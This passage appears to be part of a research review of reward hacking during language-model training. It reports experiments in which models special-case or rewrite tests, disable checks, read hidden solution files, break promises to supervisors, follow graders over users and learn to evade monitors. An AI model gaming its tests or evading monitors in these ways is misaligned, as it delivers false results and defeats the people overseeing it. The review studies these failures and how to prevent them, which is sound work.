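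The model also uses a single hacking rate for every task. A language model that could recognise the tasks it can't solve might hack only on those. It would earn the full reward of 1.0 while doing honest work on 80% of tasks, and hacking on the rest would not increase its reward. How far hacking spreads depends on whether training on the hard tasks also changes behaviour on the easy ones.

The routes may differ only in the reasoning behind them. In another of Geodesic's simulations, "aligned" and "misaligned" patterns of reasoning succeed equally often on the training tasks, but only the aligned pattern succeeds on new ones. Three runs that started with different mixtures of the two patterns looked identical throughout training. Only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern did well on the new tasks.

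### Hack bias and leakage

In the examples so far, training can adjust each route separately, or nearly so. But in a neural network, the same parameters affect honest work, hacks and failures. Moya and colleagues derive an exact condition under which hacks become a larger share of accepted outputs when parameters are shared like this. They assume a pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct output, and continuous training on the exact gradient.

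For each class of outputs, take the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. Call these vectors G for correct outputs, H for hacks and N for rejected outputs, and let q be the hack share of accepted outputs. The share grows if and only if

(H − G) · (G − N) + q × |H − G|² > 0.

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative, because hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. It grows with q if the vectors stay the same. Negative leakage works against the hacks and can outweigh the bias.

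With one logit per class, the leakage is −1 and the bias is 2q. Hacks then gain only if they make up more than half of accepted outputs, which matches the result for two tied routes. Shared parameters can change or remove that threshold.

Suppose training adjusts a single parameter, which controls how closely a coding model studies the test file before writing code. Closer study helps with honest solutions, because the tests clarify the task, and it helps twice as much with hacks that special-case them. In the formula, G − N and H − G are then both 1, so the hack share grows however small it is at the start. If the model starts with 4% honest solutions, 0.1% hacks and 95.9% failures, hacks grow from 2.4% of passing outputs to 71% by the time the pass rate reaches 94%. Honest solutions rise from 4% of all outputs to a peak of 39% and then fall to 27%, while the pass rate rises throughout.

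This shows why correctness need not fall as the share of hacks grows. Moya and colleagues prove that it falls only when the loss from the changing mix outweighs the gain from the rising pass rate. In one of their simulations, correctness fell from the start when hacks initially made up half of the accepted outputs. It rose and then fell when they initially made up 30%, and kept rising for as long as it was recorded when they initially made up 10%.

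They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, even though hacks and correct answers had been equally common in the fine-tuning data and earned the same reward. Copying a hint is presumably easier to learn than applying every rule, but small differences in how often the model produced each kind of answer before GRPO may also have contributed.

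The condition describes a single moment in training. The vectors change as the model learns, so a hack that is becoming less common now may become more common later. To evaluate the condition, a developer would also need to know which accepted outputs are hacks.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures how training spreads traits that the reward ignores. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average into the trait's covariance with reproductive success and any change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. Here, reproductive success is replaced by how strongly training favours an output. The experiment trained a model with GRPO on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Only the layers after the point of measurement could change, so a given text always had the same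 feature values. Any shift in a feature's average therefore had to come from a change in which texts the model wrote.

Over 20 updates, the Price equation accurately accounted for the shifts, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation also explains why a trait's rarity can protect a model. If the trait never appears in the sampled outputs, it has no covariance with reward, so selection can't make it more common.

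### Training on many tasks

When tasks share a model, training can favour a rare route even more strongly. Suppose a developer trains one model on M tasks. On each task, a task-specific solution has a base probability of 10%, and a general strategy that works on every task, such as exiting the test program early with a success code, has a base probability of 0.1%. Both earn full reward.

Suppose each specific solution has its own logit and the general strategy has one logit shared across all M tasks. Each specific solution's logit is then updated on only one task, while the general strategy's is updated on all of them. Under policy gradient, the general strategy gains on the specific solutions if M × 0.1% is more than 10%, or M is more than 100. This doesn't require more training, because spreading the same number of samples over more tasks gives each specific solution fewer updates but the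 general strategy as many as before. If the strategy started out ten times rarer, the threshold would be 1,000 tasks. Filtering each task separately would keep the original ratio of 100 to one, whatever the number of tasks.

*Physics of RL*, a post about a more detailed toy model, examines when training produces *reward-seeking*, the habit of reasoning about how to earn reward and then acting on that reasoning. A reward-seeker doesn't necessarily hack, since it may do honest work when that earns reward. The model could instead learn a separate set of habits for each environment, which at the extreme could be a memorised table of good actions.

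The model represents how often the AI reasons about reward in each environment, and how well it performs with and without that reasoning. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it performs better from the start and the local habits don't improve too quickly. It can also win if it starts out performing equally well but improves so much faster that it soon performs better.

With many environments, progress in one also helps in others. If reward-seeking is initially better than local habits and transfers at least as well, adding environments eventually makes it prevail over them, even from a low starting probability. The number of environments needed rises as that probability falls, roughly following a power law. Simulations showed the same tendency when the environments differed in difficulty, starting rates and similarity to one another.

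The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic: that every output falls into one of two classes, that transfer from all environments can be added up, and that improving a local skill does not help reward-seeking. One reader pointed out that skills take resources, which might favour a single general skill but might also rule out reward-seeking if it depends on local skill. Another thought that habits tied to a context might lead a model to the best strategies more readily than abstract reasoning about reward.

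Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces such qualitative arguments with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. Similar measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking.

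If varied training favours general strategies in large runs, a developer can't predict which strategy will win on a task from the base model's outputs on that task alone. A strategy that is a hundred times rarer in those outputs than the honest solution may still win because it earns reward on other tasks.

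## Does the base model's hacking rate predict which behaviour takes over?

If training can make a rare strategy overtake a common one, a developer who measures hacking in the base model needs to know how well that measurement predicts behaviour after training. In 2026, several teams measured or changed models' initial behaviour and then trained them on reward. In the simplest tests, common hacks took over sooner than rare ones. In other tests, the task, the model or the training settings mattered more than the starting rate.

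### A planted word

The simplest test is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. A program can check for the word, so nobody has to judge whether the model hacked. They repeated the experiment with six words that the model used at very different rates before training.

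| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The words took over in the order of their starting rates. "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories and still rising when its run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate above zero is low enough to be safe, because a rare hack just takes longer to take over. The experiment can't show this for much lower rates. With 128 outputs per step, a 100-step run samples 12,800 stories, so a word the model used once in a billion stories would almost certainly never appear or earn a reward.

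The three lowest rates in the table are also uncertain. They match three, two and one occurrences in 640 stories. If the sample was 640 stories, the true rate for "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere between 0.004% and 0.9%, and the true order of the three rarest words could differ from the order in the table.

The design makes starting rates look more decisive than they may be elsewhere. Adding the rewarded word to a story always raised its reward, so the hack never tied with honest work. Each run in the table also rewarded only one word, so the table shows how soon a hack took over but not which of several hacks would win. In runs that rewarded several words at once, the words most closely associated with forests spread fastest, as premise three would predict, but the post gives no figures for this.

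Another set of experiments used the same planted word, "silver", and the same prompts throughout, and varied only how the task's rules counted towards the reward. The prompts asked for a short text that followed formal rules, such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences. "Silver" reached half of the outputs after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any reward for them, after 47 when only the easiest rule counted, and after 77 when the reward was the average over seven rules.

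Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two parts of the reward compete. If the rules are so hard or so easy that every output in a group scores the same on them, only the planted word separates better outputs from worse ones. When outputs differ in how many rules they follow, much of the signal comes from the rules. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which also rules out "silver", made the hack spread faster, apparently because it made the honest part of the task harder. The post gives one onset per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

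### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

Khalifa and colleagues changed the starting model instead. They first trained eight small open models directly on their arithmetic task with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini answers that had passed the tests, 1.2% of which were hacks, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

All six models began the second stage with a hacking rate near zero. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in a final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly hacked at all, so its hacking depended on those few examples. Yet other models with the same examples and much the same starting rate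 had very different outcomes. The starting rates may still have differed, since one hack in a thousand outputs and one in a million look the same on a graph.

Another experiment used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, and got there sooner when the share of hacks was larger. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which levelled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture and reached 45% to 52% with the other two.

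The kind of hack may also depend on earlier training. Qwen2.5-7B, which nearly always disabled the check, had been trained on o4-mini's hacks, which included disabling the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which always changed the target number, was not trained on such examples. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, although the two models also differ in size.

They also measured something close to the route share of a filter. They gave the models short Python exercises from HumanEval with a few visible tests, and asked an AI judge which of the programs that passed those tests were hacks. The share of passing programs judged to be hacks rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer filtering the original models would have found the lower figures, which would have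 been a poor guide to the trained models. All the training was on the arithmetic task, and the hack that spread on HumanEval was a different one, copying expected answers from the visible tests.

### One starting model, many outcomes

The largest collection of runs comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems in 325 runs. In 305 runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tests its program. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by passing only the worked examples in the problem statement. The researchers define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks.

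In the first group, an output counts as a hack if it fails the real tests but passes its own, or if its test function is harmful, for example because it accepts a program that always returns zero. The second rule applies even when the program solves the problem. Onset therefore measures how common attempts to exploit the loophole have become, not how much of the reward they earn.

A model with a higher starting hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Even with the same starting model, the timing of onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. Drawing more outputs per problem tended to make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger groups of outputs are more likely to include a rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

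They built a simulator to predict onset before a run begins. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else, in place of the neural network. At each simulated step it draws outputs for the scheduled problems, compares their rewards within each problem and adjusts the probabilities. An outcome on one problem can also shift the probabilities for others. The simulator learns the size of these effects from real training runs.

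The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and then simulated eight training set-ups for the larger one, 100 times each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the eight set-ups. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the results of five others was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Repeated runs evidently differ a great deal. For one ordering of the problems, the error from using real runs was 45%.

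For a set-up with a low learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset and the researchers record the final step in such cases. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator also has to be trained on earlier runs with the same loophole and pool of problems, so it can't be used to warn about a hack that nobody has seen.

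All eight set-ups began with the same 4-billion-parameter model, so they had the same overall hacking rate at the start. A forecast based only on that rate would have given all eight the same onset. The simulation still depends on the base model's behaviour, because it starts from the rates of correct programs and hacks in 1,024 outputs for each problem.

### Rare hardcoding and common mistakes

The 20 runs with the second loophole are the hardest to reconcile with premise three. The prompt included instructions to write the most minimalist code and to pass the examples shown. A program that passed only those examples earned as much reward as one that passed the full tests. Among the programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong ones were relatively common and clear hardcoding of the expected answers was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate training.

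This is consistent with the claim about filtering. Both kinds of program pass, so a filter on the starting model would keep them in their original proportions, with ordinary mistakes far more common. But the case counts against extending the claim to training. A developer who had sorted the passing programs beforehand and predicted that the more common kind of failure would take over would have been wrong.

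However, a model cannot choose to repeat an ordinary mistake, because it comes from an honest attempt that happened to satisfy the examples. Rewarding that mistake makes honest attempts more likely, and many of those fail, whereas hardcoding the examples should work nearly every time.

Suppose 99% of a model's programs are honest attempts. Of these, 20% are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the examples, and 70% fail. The other 1% of programs are hardcoded and always pass. The developer keeps the programs that pass, retrains the model to use each approach as often as it appears among them, and repeats. In this example, retraining never makes honest attempts more successful.

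| Round of filtering | Correct programs among those kept | Ordinary wrong programs | Hardcoded programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 32% | 3% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 5 | 13% | 6% | 81% |

Ordinary mistakes start out ten times as common as hardcoding, but by the third round hardcoding is more common. Bayes' rule gives the correct share of each in every round. Four rounds have the same effect as choosing an approach once and requiring it to pass four times, which changes which approach is likeliest to have produced the successes. A developer who had counted attempts as well as successes would have seen that hardcoding passed on a larger share of its attempts.

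Real training could make honest attempts more successful, which would slow this down or reverse it. It could also favour hardcoding because copying answers from the examples works on every problem, while a particular bug is useful on only one. Varied training favours this kind of general strategy in *Physics of RL*, and the simulator's estimates also support this. Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on one raised hacking on the others. The program they show for the top-ranked problem returned 580,986 for one specific input and zero for any input it did not recognise.

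EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some indirect support. It describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen3 models, but in each of their runs a single loophole worked on every problem, so the habit had to generalise much less.

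The evidence for the hardcoding case is weak in places. Deng and colleagues don't report how common either kind of program was, and they tried only one set-up per model. They also define a hack unusually, as a program that passes every example and none of the remaining tests. This can include a completely wrong algorithm but not a partly right one. The program shown for the second-ranked problem returns its input unchanged unless the input is 1, and the unchanged input is the right answer for every prime number. The one for the third reverses a list of strings and joins them together. Either could be a bad guess at the algorithm, and so could some of the programs that came to dominate.

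### Measuring more than the current rate

A model's ability to explain hacks might capture something important that its hacking rate leaves out. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and how it exploited them. Two AI judges scored the replies. The paper's PRIME score is the fraction of hacks for which the model did well on all three questions.

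The model became able to judge correctness around step 27, to predict the test results around step 47 and to explain the exploit around step 103. Its hacking rate reached a sustained 25% only around step 164. The researchers grouped 200 earlier checkpoints by hacking rate and PRIME score, and measured how much the model hacked 20 steps later.

| Hacking rate now | Later rate, low score | Later rate, medium score | Later rate, high score |
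|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The current hacking rate helps predict the later rate, which rises down every column. But a model that rarely hacked and had a high score later hacked more than one that already hacked 15–30% of the time and had a low score. Part of this difference may be due to how far training had gone, because the score rises over a run and the comparison matches checkpoints by hacking rate but not by training step.

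A second experiment is harder to explain that way. At about step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward that the model could not raise by using the loopholes. After 80 steps hacking had dropped to 3%, while the PRIME score had hardly changed. They then restored the original reward, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A 3% hacking rate therefore has different implications for a model that has hacked before than for one that hasn't.

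The rates of particular hacks were just as changeable. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes at step 180, whichever one they left open accounted for 85–91% of hacks 60 steps later. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

EleutherAI found signs of a similar change during training when it tried to estimate very rare hacking rates. Early on, most hacks came from reasoning that never mentioned an exploit, but by a later checkpoint only 16.7% did. The method's first estimates were far too low, yet their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the types of exploit that later passed a 10% rate from those that didn't. The test was easy, though. It covered 16 cases, most of the cases that didn't pass 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits, and none of the training was reinforcement learning.

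### Rates that depend on the hack, the context and the grader

Even before training, a model may not have a single hacking rate to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tests finished models on text games with planted exploits. Its results can't show how training changes a starting rate, but they do show that a model's rate on one exploit can be a poor predictor of its rate on another. OpenAI's o3 read a hidden solution file in 29% of its sessions and exploited a bug in the game's code in 35%, but it never read or altered an opponent's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the first two exploits in only 7% and 8% of its sessions, but it read an opponent's instructions in 34% and altered them in 31%. A developer who had tested only the first pair of exploits would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the second pair, and vice versa.

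A model's hacking rate can also change without any training. In sessions of ten Wordle games where models remembered the earlier games, some models played several games before finding the solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Testing each model on one fresh game would miss this change.

Training can also change what a model's behaviour depends on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The difference in how the two copies write code shows whose wishes the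 model follows, but not how often it hacks.

On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The contrast was starker in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then was given a task it could complete only with that tool. Copies of the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time if the documents said the reverse. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. For the late checkpoint, a rate measured under one belief about the grader would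 therefore be badly wrong under the other.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. A model can evidently learn to hack without learning to follow the grader's preferences in general, so its hacking rate on the training tasks is a weak predictor of what it would do if the grader rewarded something else.

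## Changing which route wins

By the route-share identity, a route's share of the filtered output depends on its base probability and its chance of passing. A developer who expects selection to favour hacks can try to change the result by altering either of these or by filtering less strictly. In training, the order of the tasks also matters.

### Filtering less strictly

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution's outputs. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. With a language model as the base, a quantilizer does threshold filtering. The developer sets the threshold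 so that a fraction q of draws pass and breaks ties at random.

Let c(y) be the harm that output y causes, with zero for harmless outputs.

1. The quantilizer's probability for an output, Q(y), is p(y)/q if the output is in the top fraction and zero if it isn't. Ties at the threshold fall in between, so Q(y) never exceeds p(y)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(y) c(y).

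Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base model's, and the developer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful. With q = 1%, the factor is 100. If the base model deletes a user's files in one output per million, the quantilizer does so in at most one per 10,000. If the base rate is one per 100, the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee gets a higher average score. A method that made some output more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee for any harm that only that output causes. Within that limit, the highest average score comes from working down from the top-scoring output, multiplying each output's probability by 1/q until the total reaches one.

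In the rare-exploit example, an exponential tilt with λ = 6 raised a one-in-a-million exploit to 76% of outputs. A 1% quantilizer or best-of-100 can raise it to at most one in 10,000, because neither makes any output more than 100 times as likely.

The limit also applies to whole routes, so it restricts premise three. A route with a base probability under 0.5% can't supply most of a 1% quantilizer's outputs, however well it scores. The limit doesn't determine which of the more common routes wins. In the bell-curve example, where hacks are 1% of base outputs, the limit would allow all of a 1% quantilizer's outputs to be hacks, but the actual share would be about 12%.

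Gentler selection lowers performance. In the pass/fail example, only 5% of base outputs pass, so half of the top 10% that a 10% quantilizer samples from are failures.

The guarantee also weakens if the score can be wrong in both directions, as Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the score never underrates an output and overrates base outputs by 0.001 points on average, it overrates a 1% quantilizer's outputs by at most 0.1 points on average. If it can also underrate outputs by up to 0.01 points, that limit rises to about 1.1 points, because errors that cancel out under the base model may not cancel out after selection. If there is no limit on underrating, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

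Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of human play and a deliberately flawed score. For a simulated hopping robot, the score was how far the robot leaned forward. In all three games, quantilizers achieved better true performance than reinforcement learning on the flawed score. Compared with imitating all the recordings, a 1% quantilizer did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. Small samples may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four.

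MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent does harm only if three successive steps all go a particular way. A quantilizer that selects the top 1% at each step can make that combination up to 100³, or a million, times as likely. Selecting the top 1% of complete three-step sequences makes it at most 100 times as likely, but the developer has to generate and score whole sequences.

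### Changing the base model

A developer can also make hacks rarer before selection begins, which changes the base probabilities in premise three. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether training a model on documents about hacking affects how often it hacks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which Claude often hacks its reward and one in which it never does. Both collections discuss hacking, but neither contains examples of it.

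The researchers continued pretraining several Anthropic models on one collection or the other, making three passes through 149.9 million tokens of the first or 92.3 million of the second. The difference in size probably mattered little, because most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens. They then gave the models leading requests, such as one for a highly persuasive phone review, and used AI classifiers to look for hacks and for reasoning about reward.

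| Model and behaviour | No added documents | "Claude often hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pattern had exceptions. The first collection did not increase hacking in the second-largest model of the series, and the second collection did not reduce it in the smallest. Some of the hacks were debatable, such as pretentious language in a description of an artwork.

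If the XL model's changes carried over to the pass/fail example, the hack share of the filtered output would rise from 20% to 33% with the first collection of documents, or fall to 16% with the second. Neither collection would change which route is the most common.

Later training weakened the effect. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only answer format, Haiku tried to overwrite a test function in 0.09% of coding tasks if it had read that Claude often hacks, compared with 0.02% if it had read neither collection. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero. Some smaller differences in sycophancy and milder hacks remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

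The documents could still affect later training even when the rate after post-training was low. In another experiment, supervised training left all the models with very little reward-seeking. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged hacking, and the models previously trained on documents about a hacking Claude ended up with substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

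Models given extra pretraining on either collection earned less reward in later training and wrote correct Python functions less often than models without it. A developer would have to weigh this loss of ability against a fairly small drop in hacking.

Removing actual hacks from the fine-tuning data may take less work. When Khalifa and colleagues did this before reinforcement learning on their arithmetic task, the models kept their legitimate performance. Finding the hacks requires the true answers, but only once, for a fixed set of examples.

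### Removing a route from the accepted set

A better grader can reject a hack that used to pass, which sets that route's chance of passing to zero. If the route supplied a share s of the filtered output, the share of every other route, including honest work and the remaining hacks, grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − s).

Suppose that on a hard task the base model has four routes that always pass the tests. It solves the problem in 0.1% of draws, special-cases the tests in 1%, rewrites the test file in 0.3% and redefines equality in 0.05%.

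| Hacks the grader rejects | Honest solutions | Special-casing | Rewritten test file | Redefined equality | Draws per kept output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 69% | 21% | 3% | 69 |
| Special-casing | 22% | 0% | 67% | 11% | 222 |
| Special-casing and rewritten test files | 67% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 667 |

The first repair removes the most common hack, and the next most common replaces it with almost the same share of the output. Honest work supplies most of the output only after the second repair. Both results are premise three applied to a shorter list of routes. Each repair makes premise four less likely to hold, but the developer ends up needing almost ten times as many draws per kept output as at the start.

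Training can redirect a model in a similar way. After Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, exploitation of the third rose to between 49% and 61% of outputs, above the earlier 40% total for all three. Closing the loopholes didn't stop hacking from increasing, but it may not have caused the increase, since hacking was already rising beforehand.

Finding every route to close is also hard. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a recurring hack in which a coding agent finds the published fix for a bug and copies it. After cleaning up the training environments, the developers searched them adversarially for remaining exploits and found many they had never seen during training.

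### Screening out hacks or penalising them

During reinforcement learning, a developer can run a monitor that flags suspected hacks. The developer can then drop the flagged outputs from the training update, much as a filter would (*screening*), or keep them in the update but lower their reward, so that training discourages them (a *penalty*).

In a benchmark of both methods, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole, also used by Deng and colleagues, that lets the model supply its own test function. At first, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of outputs. Without intervention, hacks outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained model hacked in 79% of outputs. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also wrote its own test function.

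With a monitor that made no mistakes, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer kept hacking at about 0%. With screening and the same monitor, hacking reached 0.9%, even though no successful hack contributed to an update. The researchers point to correct answers that also tried to replace the test function. The monitor didn't flag these, so training kept rewarding the habit of writing a replacement. This is a gap in premise one, because exact conditioning on unflagged outputs would give hacks zero probability, while gradient training on the same outputs can make them more common.

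Neither method reduced coding performance when the monitor was perfect. Both resulting models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

Choosing between penalties and screening was harder when the monitor made mistakes. When the researchers flipped some of the monitor's labels, penalties still prevented more hacking than screening did, but they hurt coding performance more. A penalty takes away the reward for a correct answer that is wrongly flagged, whereas screening only ignores the answer.

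Accuracy alone didn't determine how well a monitor prevented hacking. With penalties, a probe that read the model's internal activity was right about 80% of the time during training and kept hacking at 0%. A monitor with randomly flipped labels was right 90% of the time, but hacking averaged 15% because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. The probe may have detected an early sign of hacking that the more accurate monitor missed, but three runs per condition are too few to be confident.

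A model may also learn to fool the monitor, which is a new route to high reward because the monitor is then part of the grader. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models could evade even highly accurate probes and AI judges by exploiting their consistent mistakes. When a monitor gave the model more information to learn from, it suppressed hacking better but was evaded more often. Improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to zero in two other settings, where the hacks were flattery in medical chats and invented facts in biographies.

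On the arithmetic task, Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties kept hacking below 20% while true performance continued to improve. Raising the penalty also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

### What spreads when no hack is kept

Even a perfect filter for hacks can leave behind traits that lead to hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it special-cased them 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected answers that were not hacks and removed any hacks that remained. They checked the resulting set partly by hand and found two or three special-cased solutions that their AI judge had missed.

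They then trained the model on these honest answers without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked more often than before training. When they trained it on the same answers with the original prompt in place, it hacked less often.

The reasoning accompanying the answers may explain this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Because training left out the prompt that had encouraged such reasoning, the model learned to produce it unprompted.

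Training on honest answers could raise the hacking rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of outputs and hacks in 30% of those, for an overall hacking rate of 3%. After training, it reasons this way in 50% of outputs and hacks in 10% of those, so the overall rate rises to 5%. If a model reasoned this way in 90% of outputs before training and ended with the same two rates, its overall hacking rate would instead fall from 27% to 5%.

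The results for other models fit this pattern. The same answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model tested, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. But the researchers didn't try training on the code alone, which would have shown directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They also say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, since it depends on an unusual change of prompt.

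The experiment breaks premise one because the researchers filtered the outputs of a model that had been told to hack, then trained the model to produce them under a neutral prompt. The training target was therefore not the neutral model conditioned on honest answers.

Sampling outputs under one prompt and training on them under another can reduce hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes sampling under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on the outputs as if the prompts had permitted it. This made models less likely to special-case incorrect tests or overwrite evaluation functions, with no change to the reward. A related method, *inoculation prompting*, uses prompts that request or permit the hack during training and removes them afterwards. It also reduced hacking on the arithmetic task, but Khalifa and colleagues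 found that it lowered true performance early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

The Price equation explains how a trait can spread without being rewarded itself. Let ω(y) be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of output y, and let s(y) be how strongly y shows the trait.

1. After the update, the trait's average is the old model's average of ω × s.
2. The new probabilities must add up to one, so ω averages one under the old model.
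3. The change in the trait is therefore (average of ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s), which is the covariance of ω and s.

For a threshold filter, ω is 1/P(score ≥ t) for outputs that pass and zero for the rest. The change in a trait's average is then its average among passing outputs minus its average among all outputs. A trait that is more common among passing outputs than among all outputs spreads, whether or not it helped them pass.

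*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a test of this using *sycophancy*, here the tendency to follow a user's suggestion even when it is wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarded only correct answers, and varied how often the suggestion was right. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation, while wrong suggestions hardly influenced models whose training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time. The questions had four options, so a suggestion that was right 25% of the time was no better than a random guess, and following it was not associated with reward.

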